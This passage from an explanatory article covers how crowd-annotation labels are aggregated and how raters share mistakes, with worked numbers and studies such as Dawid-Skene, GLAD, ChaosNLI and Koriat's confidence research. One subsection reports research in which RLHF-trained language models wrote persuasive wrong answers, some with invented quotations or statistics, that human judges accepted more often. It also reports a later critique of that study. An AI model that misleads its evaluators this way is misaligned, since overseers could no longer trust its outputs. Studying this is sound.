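| help (verb) | 0.26 | 58% | 81% |
| ask (verb) | 0.20 | 45% | 83% |

So we can be confident in labels from many raters even when agreement among a few is low. Individual crowdworkers were not especially accurate. By the model's estimate, they recognized the most common sense of "help" 73% of the time on average and some rare senses only 11% of the time. But their mistakes were informative, because when one of them chose sense 1, the true label was often sense 6.

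However, the confidence comes from the model, and the study had no answer key to check it against. Confidence also reaches 0.99 easily with 25 independent votes. If raters choose the right sense half the time and spread their errors evenly over seven others, each extra vote multiplies the odds by 7, so a three-vote lead over the runner-up gives odds of 343 to 1.

For about half the words, the model's labels matched the students' on only a modest share of sentences. Passonneau and Carpenter prefer the model's labels, partly because the students' labels have no measure of confidence and were no more informative than a crowdworker's. But some disagreements come from how the dictionary divides a word's senses. For 19% of the sentences with "meet", the students chose the sense of meeting a need, while most crowdworkers favoured satisfying a condition, a sense that the next edition of the dictionary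 dropped. From a high probability for either label, the builder can learn which one this crowd prefers, but not whether the distinction is sound.

### Adding the difficulty of items

Under the Dawid-Skene model, a rater has the same error rates on every item with the same true label. Real items vary in difficulty, and this alone can break conditional independence, because raters who never influence each other still tend to fail on the same hard items. Suppose three raters are always right on 600 of 1,000 items and guess by coin flip on the other 400, as in the guessing model. Each is right 80% of the time overall. They agree on about 700 items, and about 50 of those agreed labels, or 7%, are wrong. Bayes' rule gives only 1.5% for raters who are 80% accurate on every item.

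Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, address this with a model called GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each rater and the true labels. The probability that a rater labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

where α is the rater's ability and β, which is always positive, measures how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 62% of the time when β is 0.25. When β is close to zero, everyone is close to a coin flip. A negative α describes a rater who tends to give the opposite of the right answer, and the model reverses that person's votes.

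In one of the paper's simulations, 50 raters labelled 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Every rater was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54% of the time. Majority voting mislabelled 11.2% of the images, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but the error rate for majority voting makes sense only if there were 25 bad raters for every good one.

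Dawid-Skene is weak here because it averages each rater's accuracy over easy and hard images. Bad raters appear to be right 77% of the time and good raters 97.5%, so a good rater's vote counts as much as about three bad raters' votes. On the hard images, it should count as much as about 18.

GLAD's advantage on real images was smaller. Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to separate smiles of enjoyment from social smiles in 160 photographs, and used two certified experts' labels as the answer key. GLAD agreed with the experts on 78% of photographs, while the majority vote agreed with them on 72%. Even with about 22 labels per photograph, GLAD differed from the experts on 35 photographs. If the crowdworkers were better than chance and their errors were independent, that many labels should have led to far fewer mistakes, although the experts may also have been wrong on some photographs.

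GLAD's formula can't represent a misleading item, because it gives every rater with positive ability at least a 50% chance of being right on every item. When competent raters agree on a wrong answer, GLAD therefore treats it as correct.

### Comparisons on real data

Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested six models and majority voting on four datasets with known labels. On two of them, nearly every method had the same accuracy, about 99% on one and 94% on the other. The remaining two datasets were 800 entailment items, for which Snow and colleagues had collected ten labels each, and 5,892 phrases that players of an online game had sorted by how the phrases refer to things in a text.

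| Method | Entailment | Phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% |
| One error table for all raters | 89% | 87% |
| Item difficulty only | 89% | not tested |
| Dawid-Skene | 92% | 94% |
| Dawid-Skene with error rates drawn from a common population | 93% | 89% |
| Rater ability and item difficulty | 93% | not tested |
| MACE, which estimates how often each rater answers without regard to the item | 93% | 93% |

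Most of the improvement came from distinguishing between raters. Adding difficulty to a model that already distinguished between them made no visible difference on the entailment items, and the phrases had too few labels for the difficulty models. The game had a few skilled players and many weak ones, which probably explains why assuming a single population did worse there. Paun and colleagues used a small sample of known labels, about five items per category, to avoid the mirror-image solution.

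Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, which adapted models developed for exams to data without an answer key. On four of six datasets, one of these models recovered the labels best, but by small margins. The models estimated item difficulty less reliably than rater ability. Separate error tables helped most on photographs of lookalike animals, where raters confuse particular species.

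### Checking the probabilities

A method can choose the right label most of the time and still give it the wrong probability. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tests for this on 39 datasets labelled by people. It groups items by the probability that a method gave its chosen label, then compares that probability with the share of labels in the group that were right. If labels given a probability of 95% are right 85% of the time, the error is 10 percentage points.

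| Method | Average error, in points | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 |

Dawid-Skene and GLAD were overconfident. Majority voting, with the share of votes used as a probability, was underconfident, as Bayes' rule predicts for good raters. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time and four of them choose the same label, the probability that the label is right is 98.5%, but the share of votes is only 80%.

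The correction raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If T is 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The builder chooses T using items whose true labels are known from a source other than the vote. The correction doesn't change which label wins. Because it uses one T for the whole dataset, it also can't single out the items on which raters made a shared error.

Even without correction, the probabilities are useful for ranking items. When Paun and colleagues removed the items a model was least certain about, the accuracy of the rest rose on all three datasets they tried. A builder can therefore use a cut-off of 0.99 to choose cleaner items, but shouldn't report that 99% of them are right without checking a sample.

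### When errors are correlated

The models fail most seriously when raters share a mistake that ordinary difficulty doesn't explain. Suppose 1,000 comments again include 800 harmless ones, 140 plain insults and 60 sarcastic insults. Five raters each flag 95% of the plain insults, 10% of the sarcastic ones and 5% of the harmless comments, and their answers are otherwise independent.

The votes form two clear groups, with about 140 comments that nearly everyone flags and 860 that hardly anyone does. Dawid-Skene will therefore estimate that 14% of comments are insults, although 20% are. It will also estimate that each rater catches about 95% of insults, although each catches about 70%. If none of the five raters flags a comment, the model's estimate of the chance that it is an insult is about 1 in 15 million, but about 1 in 18 such comments is a sarcastic insult.

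Adding one better rater does not solve the problem. Suppose a sixth person labels all 1,000 comments correctly. The model will treat their 60 correct flags on sarcastic insults as false alarms. When the other five raters have missed a sarcastic insult, the model will estimate the probability that it is an insult at only about one in a million, even with the sixth rater's vote. This happens because the model estimates each rater's accuracy only from how well their votes fit everyone else's.

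Medical researchers face the same problem when they use these models to assess diagnostic tests and no definitive test exists. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests may depend on the same biological marker, or may all work better on severe cases, and that ignoring this can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that the model overestimates the tests' accuracy if errors are positively correlated across all of them, though the study found no convincing evidence of such correlation in its own laboratory data.

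A method that assumes raters err independently can assign a probability near 1 to the wrong label, even when it has the correct error rate for each rater. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct an example with three raters in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, which studies language models that act as raters and may share training data and habits. They also prove that adding raters need not help, because with some probability the whole group gives the same wrong answer, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. Their alternative adds a term for each pair of raters that captures how much the two tend to vote together beyond what the true label explains.

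A model can estimate correlations between raters only if there are enough raters. With two labels, three raters can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The Dawid-Skene model already has seven unknowns, one for the frequency of the labels and two for each rater, so there is no data left over to test whether the raters are independent. Four raters give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which makes it possible to check whether a model with correlations fits better.

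But some shared errors can't be detected from the votes alone. If raters flagged sarcastic insults exactly as often as harmless comments, both kinds of comment would get the same patterns of votes, and no model of the votes could separate them, however many raters there were.

Error rates measured against known labels can at least correct the overall count. In the example, a rater flags 17.9% of all comments. If a check on a representative sample shows that raters flag 69.5% of insults and 5% of harmless comments, the share of insults is (0.179 − 0.05) / (0.695 − 0.05), or 20%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that this kind of correction does not require raters to err independently. The correction adds the missing 6% of comments to the total but does not show which comments they are.

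## When raters agree on a wrong answer

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake, because they may take the same shortcut in reasoning, lack the same knowledge, misread the same instructions or fall for the same persuasive wording. Items that cause these shared mistakes are misleading, and they limit how accurate the labels can be in the subset of items raters agree on, however many people label it.

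### How misleading items limit accuracy

Suppose that 30% of the items in a yes-or-no dataset are easy, so that each rater is right 95% of the time, and 70% are hard, so that each rater is right 52% of the time. Within each group, the raters err independently. Three raters all give the right label on 0.3 × 0.95³ + 0.7 × 0.52³ = 35.6% of the items and all give the wrong label on 7.7%, so a unanimous label is right 82% of the time.

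We now change a tenth of all items from hard to misleading, so that each rater is right on them only 5% of the time. The table shows how often a unanimous label is right in each dataset.

| Raters, all agreeing | No misleading items | A tenth of items misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 82% | 69% |
| 5 | 94% | 73% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 75% |

Adding raters removes hard items from the unanimous set but not misleading ones, because raters agree on misleading items as often as on easy ones. The dataset has three easy items for every misleading one, so the accuracy of unanimous labels settles at 75%. If only 1% of items were misleading, it would settle at about 97%.

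A builder who chose the dataset with the higher agreement rate would choose the worse one. Three raters are unanimous on 43% of the items in the first dataset and 49% in the second, because people agree more often on a misleading item than on a hard one.

Adding raters helps when items mislead people less strongly. If each rater were right on 15% of the misleading items instead of 5%, unanimous labels would be right 81% of the time with five raters and 97% with twenty. But twenty raters would all agree on only about a third of the easy items, so the builder would pay for twenty labels per item and keep about 11% of the dataset.

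### Reasoning slips and missing knowledge

In a well-known puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, but the puzzle leaves out whether Anne is married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The options are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

More than 80% of people choose "cannot be determined" when asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person, according to Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense* describes how the psychologist Keith Stanovich uses the puzzle to show that people avoid mental effort. They notice that they don't know whether Anne is married and conclude that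 they can't answer, without trying both cases.

If 80% of raters take this shortcut, a majority of five raters will be wrong 94% of the time, and all five will choose the same wrong answer 33% of the time.

The answer options may contribute to the mistake. *Decision Trees and Disjunctive Problems* discusses two other puzzles, from a 2002 study by Toplak and Stanovich, on which 91% and 74% of participants chose the option that no solution was possible. It suggests that without this option, people would probably have felt forced to work through the cases. A builder who wants to let raters skip an item should therefore offer "I am unsure" separately from "the question has no answer", which is a claim about the item and can be wrong.

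Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, uses the puzzle to warn that many labelling platforms would reward the majority here and penalize the raters who solved it. A similar problem affects a test of whether a language model can replace a human rater. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose replacing one person's label on each item with the model's and checking that agreement does not fall by more than a small margin. On a set of puzzles like this one, where 80% of people make the same mistake and the rest are right, two people would match 68% of the time. A model that always made the common mistake would match a person 80% of the time, while a model that solved every puzzle would match a person only 20% of the time. The test would therefore pass the first model and fail the second, even though the second is better. Omar and colleagues designed the test to check whether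 a model preserves the judgments raters share, which is useful only when those judgments are right.

Missing knowledge can also lead people to the same wrong answer. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008), 41 psychology students answered 105 general-knowledge questions with two options each. On 13 questions, at least 28 students chose the wrong answer, and on average only 23% were right. If the students had guessed at random, we would expect 28 or more to be wrong on only one or two of the 105 questions.

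One explanation Koriat discusses is that people who don't know an answer work it out from clues. Someone asked which of two cities has more inhabitants might choose the one with a famous football team. People rely on this clue because it is right for most pairs of cities, but when it is wrong, they all choose the same wrong city. The 13 questions don't show how common such exceptions are, because Koriat looked for questions that mislead people.

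### Instructions that raters do not follow

Sometimes several raters depart from the written rules in the same way. For *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote a detailed rulebook each for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment rulebook is more than 300 lines long. Four people and several language models read the rules and then relabelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that researchers use to test language models.

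Berlin and Swanda then compared the majority label from three people with the majority label from three models on whether the user intended harm, and examined all 91 disagreements. They traced these disagreements to two habits of the human raters. The raters treated the categories as exclusive, although the rules called for a separate decision on each one. For example, they filed a request under financial harm and therefore did not mark it as non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming content without checking the conditions in the rules, such as when they marked a death threat as harassment although it had no identifiable target.

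Raters also followed their own opinion instead of a rule. The rulebook for non-violent crime lists piracy, but three of the four raters did not flag a request for a way to download a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda mention 100 similar requests but found only 91 conflicts in total, so the votes on some of those requests must have gone differently.

This evidence comes from Berlin and Swanda, who argue that models should produce the labels and who work for Cisco AI Defense, which builds systems that detect harmful content. They also wrote the rules and judged whether the people or the models had followed them. They do not report in how many of the 91 conflicts the people were unanimous. The models were unanimous more often than the people in all three categories, but models can also share mistakes.

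In another case, agreement among the raters exposed a problem with the rules. The first version of the harassment rulebook missed 26 conversations that people had labelled as harassment, and all four raters had agreed on 23 of them. Most of the 23 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, and the rules excluded political criticism. After Berlin and Swanda revised the rulebook in several steps, the share of human-labelled harassment it missed fell from 65% to 48%. They used the human labels as the standard for this comparison, although elsewhere they use the written rules. When raters unanimously contradict a rule, the builder has to decide whether they misread it or whether it fails to express the project's aims.

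### Persuasive answers

When raters judge text written by a language model, its tone can mislead them all into the same mistake. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers assertive and others hesitant. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers labelled 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

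The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in hesitant answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer in the hesitant ones. The hesitant answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, but they sounded less reliable.

Raters can have this bias and still agree fairly well. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement on factual errors (Gwet's AC1) was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues consider good. Yet the crowdworkers marked answers to the wrong prompt as less factual, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

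The comparison depends on the researchers' own labels, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. They had written the hidden instructions and knew what effect they were looking for.

Training can make wrong answers more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They hired 35 people with reading experience, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. To train the programming model, they replaced the reward model with two simple tests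 that imitated how people check programs, and rewarded the language model when its programs passed.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbot answers | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
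| Programs, two simple tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three set-ups. The raters used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained, so they had not become careless. Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented quotations or statistics, and others made a consistent case for a wrong answer where the untrained model would have contradicted itself.

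If each rater independently accepts 47% of wrong answers, three raters will unanimously accept 10% of them. If each accepts 70%, they will unanimously accept 34%. These estimates assume that every wrong answer is equally convincing. If some are more convincing than others, unanimous acceptance will be more common.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the study's claim about training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the passages at all. The language model therefore had a strong incentive to sound right but little chance of learning to answer correctly. The original study's first author told them that the human judges in earlier work had not seen the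 whole passage either.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, using the full passages, a newer model and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original set-up. In their post on ICLR Blogposts, they also report that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were cut off, but they did not rerun that task.

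Their findings weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. However, they did not repeat the human ratings, and the problems they found do not directly affect those ratings. People accepted the wrong answers at the rates in the table, regardless of why the models wrote them. A builder whose raters have only a few minutes per item should expect all of them to approve some well-written wrong answers.

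### Confidence follows the popular answer

Confidence ratings could help reveal a shared mistake if raters feel less sure when they are wrong. Koriat's students rated their confidence in each answer from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. The table shows how closely a student's confidence was related to being right, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, 0 is none, and a negative number means the student was more confident when wrong.

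| Kind of question | Number of questions | Relationship between confidence and being right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most students right | 35 | 0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 0.04 |
| Most students wrong | 13 | −0.24 |
| All questions | 105 | 0.24 |

On the 13 misleading questions, students were 69% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. Of the 39 students whose answers allowed the comparison, 29 were more confident in their wrong answers to these questions than in their right ones. Koriat found the same pattern in both the more knowledgeable and the less knowledgeable half of the students.

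He suggests that people judge an answer partly by how easily it comes to them. The students chose popular answers faster than unpopular ones, whether or not the answers were right, and felt more confident in answers they had chosen quickly. When they answered all the questions a second time, they were more likely to repeat a popular answer than an unpopular one. So neither a quick response nor a rater giving the same label a week later is good evidence against a shared mistake.

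The pattern has appeared in other tasks. Koriat (2011) found it in judgements about what people saw. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, reports 16 experiments in which more confident answers were more likely to be right on items that most people got right, and more likely to be wrong on items that most people got wrong. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, paired people after they had answered and took the more confident person's answer. This was more accurate than the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but it made the results worse on questions that most people got wrong.

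Raters' confidence is still useful for most datasets, since the popular answer to an ordinary question is usually right. A builder can drop items on which raters feel unsure, and many of those will be hard items on which they were close to guessing. But like adding raters, this leaves the misleading items in place, so in the example at the start of this section the accuracy of the remaining labels would approach 75% but not exceed it.

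### Audits of agreed labels

A majority of doctors can make the same error when grading a medical image. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause et al., 2018) examined how doctors grade photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It compared the majority grade from a group of ophthalmologists with a grade that retina specialists had settled by discussion. The majority recognized 83.8% of the cases that the specialists graded as moderate or worse, and missed about one in six. When the two grades differed, the most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is easy to overlook.

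These labels came from majority votes, so unanimous labels may have been more accurate. The specialists' grades are also judgements, and in a discussion one persuasive doctor can win over colleagues who were right. But discussion also lets a doctor who has seen a faint sign point it out to the others instead of simply being outvoted.

SWE-bench Verified shows that reviewers can also unanimously approve flawed items. It is a set of 500 programming problems for testing language models, each with tests that decide whether a solution is correct. OpenAI had three experienced developers check each candidate problem and kept it only if none of them reported a serious fault in the description or the tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in the set that models often failed. It found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole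 set.

The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems. OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, and tests that reject correct solutions are more common among those because they cause failures. The selection also made the audit effective, because auditors could look through many failed attempts for correct solutions that a test had rejected, while a developer reading only the test would have to imagine them.

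Builders can find items to audit in a similar way without new labels. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) reused three models' answers to 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. Either the key is wrong on these questions or the models share a mistake.

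The models may well share mistakes. When two of them both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time. This fell to 26% or 27% when Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the answers between questions. They therefore treat the 134 questions as a list for people to review, and do not claim that the key is wrong on all of them.

A dataset builder can measure how often human raters choose the same wrong answer by testing them on items whose answers are known. If two raters are both wrong on a four-option question and each picks at random among the three wrong options, they will choose the same one a third of the time. A much higher rate means that raters favor particular wrong options, which is a reason to be more suspicious of unanimous labels on the rest of the dataset.

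### Checking unanimous items

The most direct check is to have an expert label a random sample of the unanimous items without seeing the raters' labels. If the expert finds no errors in 100 items, the builder can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the unanimous labels are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 items without an error. A rare label needs its own sample. If 5% of the unanimous labels are "abusive", a sample of 100 will contain only about five of them, too few to judge how reliable that label is.

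An expert who is wrong 3% of the time will dispute roughly three of every 100 correct labels, so a second expert should review the disputed ones. An expert may also make the same mistake as the raters. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few of a model's answers may find them convincing for the same reasons everyone else does. An expert therefore needs more time than the raters had and a way to check the answer that the raters didn't have, such as reading the whole passage or running a program.

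A second check is to have raters from a different pool label the unanimous items. In the example with misleading items, five raters agree on about 348 of every 1,000 items, and 93 of those labels are wrong. Suppose three raters from another pool match the first pool's accuracy on easy and hard items but are each right 70% of the time on the misleading ones. If the builder keeps only the items on which all three confirm the label, about 206 items remain and 98% of their labels are right, up from 73%. The filter also discards about 53 correct labels.

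If the second pool falls for the misleading items as often as the first, accuracy only rises to 75%. The builder can't tell from the agreement between the pools which of these situations applies, so they have to choose the second pool based on the mistakes raters are likely to make. For example, if raters might lack medical knowledge, the second pool should have medical training. Hiring slightly better raters of the same kind may not be enough. When the pools disagree, the builder still has to find out which one is right.

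Asking raters to write down their reasons can reveal mistakes that can't be seen from their labels. One of Wen and colleagues' raters accepted a wrong answer and explained that the statement and the statistics supported it, but the model had invented the statistics. Someone reading that comment would know to check the statistics, which they wouldn't know from the label "correct" alone. On the puzzle about Anne, a rater who writes "we don't know whether she is married" has revealed the shortcut they took.

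Reasons help only if the reader can recognize a bad one. A builder who has taken the same shortcut will find the comment about Anne sensible. Reasons also take time to write, and people may invent them after choosing an answer by instinct. It is probably most efficient to collect them for a random sample and look for several raters who give the same weak argument.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, ask each person for an answer and for an estimate of how many others will choose it. They then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than the group predicted. One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

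Suppose 65% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 80% of others to say yes. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg but also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5% for yes and 23.5% for no. Since 35% actually say no, a method that selects the answer given more often than predicted would choose "no". It works because people who know the right answer can often foresee the mistake, but few of those who make it foresee the right answer.

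The method fails if the people who are right don't realize that others are wrong. Suppose 20% of raters follow a rule that the other 80% have misread, and everyone thinks the rule is obvious. The 20% expect 90% of raters to agree with them, and the 80% expect 5% to disagree with them. On average, raters then predict that 22% will give the right label. Only 20% do, so the method selects the wrong one.

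The "surprisingly popular" method can't correct a unanimous label. It selects an answer that more people give than the group predicted, so it can't select an answer that nobody gave. The method needs a panel large enough to include someone who knows better. If 95% of people get an item wrong, five raters will all be wrong 77% of the time and fifty raters about 8% of the time.

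## Telling ambiguous items from mistakes when raters disagree

A split vote is a sign that something may be wrong with an item, but it doesn't show the cause. Suppose five people judge the comment "you people never learn", and three call it abusive. The other two may have clicked without reading, or they may not know that the comment replied to a post about a religious minority. The instructions may not say whether insults to groups count. The comment may have two defensible readings, since "you people" could mean an ethnic group or the supporters of a football club. Or all five may read it the same way but disagree about how rude a comment must be to count as abusive.

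The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. A careless label needs correcting, an unclear rule needs rewriting, and a real difference of opinion may be worth recording. The vote count is a poor guide to the cause, because mistakes on clear items also produce narrow votes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no items are clear and each rater gets them wrong 10% of the time, while opinion on the other 100 divides 60–40. Five raters will split 3–2 on about 73 of the clear items and 58 of the divided ones. A dataset builder who treated every 3–2 item as ambiguous would be wrong about more than half of them.

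### Collecting more labels

When an item has many labels, random mistakes make up only a small share of them, while real disagreement between raters remains visible. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, used this to build a dataset called ChaosNLI. Natural language inference is another name for textual entailment, and their raters could call the second statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers selected 3,113 items from two older datasets on which only three of the original five raters had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. The majority label changed on 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% of those from the other.

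Two items each got a 3–2 vote for "definitely correct" from their first five raters, but the next 100 raters voted very differently on them. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Of the next 100 raters, 93 chose "neither". In the other, a person glides with a parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The next 100 raters split 50–50 between "definitely correct" and "neither".

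To interpret these counts, a builder needs to know how often attentive raters make mistakes on clear items. Nie and colleagues measured this with items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had agreed. People had to get five of them right before they could start, and about 40% failed. After a short training phase, roughly one item in ten was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%. The raters' average accuracy settled at about 92%. Mistakes alone could therefore explain the seven dissenting votes on the headphones item, but not an even split on the parachute item.

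The original majority for the headphones item may have been chance. If 7% of people choose "definitely correct", at least three of five raters will do so about three times in 1,000. That would happen about 30 times in a set of 10,000 similar items, the size of the set this one came from.

At the rate Nie and colleagues paid, 100 labels for one item cost up to $5, but fewer are often enough. Suppose a builder wants to separate clear items, on which 8% of votes are mistakes, from items that divide people 70–30. If the builder collects 20 labels per item and flags those with at least four dissenting votes as divided, 7% of the clear items are wrongly flagged and 11% of the divided ones are missed. With five labels and a cut-off of two dissenting votes, 5% of the clear items are wrongly flagged, but 53% of the divided ones are missed.

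Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, had raters use a slider to show how likely a statement was to be true. Fifty crowdworkers rated each of 500 sentence pairs. After removing unreliable raters and four pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

One study tested whether people disagree only because of noise, in which case the ratings for a pair should form one hump around the true answer. It fitted two curves to most of the ratings for each pair, one with a single hump and one that could have several, then tested both on ten held-back ratings. Most pairs needed only one hump, but about 20% had a substantial second group of answers, and the extra humps generally helped predict the held-back ratings. In one case, raters differed over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

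The 20% may be too low, because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped 14 raters whose answers correlated poorly with other raters' answers. That removes careless raters, but it can also remove people with unusual opinions. Checking raters on clear items, as Nie and colleagues did, carries less of this risk.

Missing context does not seem to explain the divisions. In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave raters a pair of words, the same words in sentences, or a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56 as raters saw more. Fatigue from reading longer passages could account for some of the rise, but it should scatter the answers rather than form a second group, and second groups were more pronounced with sentences and paragraphs than with the words alone.

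Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, cites this study as finding plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a lasting second group of raters can't come from scattered mistakes. One of the groups may still share a misunderstanding, as most people do on the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George.

### Asking the same raters again

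Asking the same raters again can separate settled differences between them from indecision. If ten raters split 5–5 because each flipped a coin, each has an even chance of giving the opposite answer two weeks later. If they split 5–5 because five firmly believe "yes" and five firmly believe "no", they will all repeat their answers.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, tried this on items that earlier raters had often disagreed about, using 50 from each of four datasets. Thirty crowdworkers started, and 16 completed both rounds, which were two weeks apart. The last column of the table is the third column divided by the second.

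| Task | Two raters disagree | A rater changes their own label | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 81% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neutral? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 85% |
| Does the statement follow from the text? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 66% |
| Does the phrase refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 82% |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 77% |

If raters differed only because each of them wavered, they would disagree with themselves as often as with others, and the ratio would be 100%. It would be zero if they differed only in settled opinions. So wavering accounts for about three quarters of the disagreement on these items, and possibly more, because some raters may have repeated a label from memory.

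Stable differences between raters mattered most when they judged whether a statement follows from a text, which many researchers regard as an objective question. These differences mattered less when raters judged offensive language, but with only 16 raters, that contrast may be due to chance.

Abercrombie and colleagues propose that an item is subjective if raters disagree with each other but not with their own earlier labels, and ambiguous or difficult if they disagree with both. To test this, they asked two researchers to classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their final classifications had no significant relationship to how consistently the crowdworkers had labelled the items. Another reason to doubt the proposal is that a rater who has misunderstood a rule will probably misapply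 it in the same way two weeks later.

Few projects ask the same raters to label items twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. Two of those papers examined the time between labelings, and both found that raters became less consistent as it grew, so a self-agreement figure means little unless that interval is also reported.

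### Asking for reasons

Raters who explain their labels may notice their own mistakes, and *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) builds a procedure on this idea. Four raters, all master's students in computational linguistics or members of the research team, labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they read all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

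The researchers count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation. In one item, the text mentions that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints, and raters judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. The four raters used all three labels. In the second round, the rater who had chosen "definitely correct" and the one who had chosen "definitely incorrect" both rejected their own explanations, which left only "neither".

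| | Different labels, all items | Labels per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the second round | 878 | 1.76 |
| At least one rater stood by their own explanation | 749 | 1.50 |
| At least two other raters accepted an explanation | 642 | 1.28 |

The raters themselves judged 129 of the 878 labels to be errors. The paper also reports that raters identified 188 items as errors, but 129 labels can come from at most 129 items. The 188 figure probably counts items with at least one rejected explanation.

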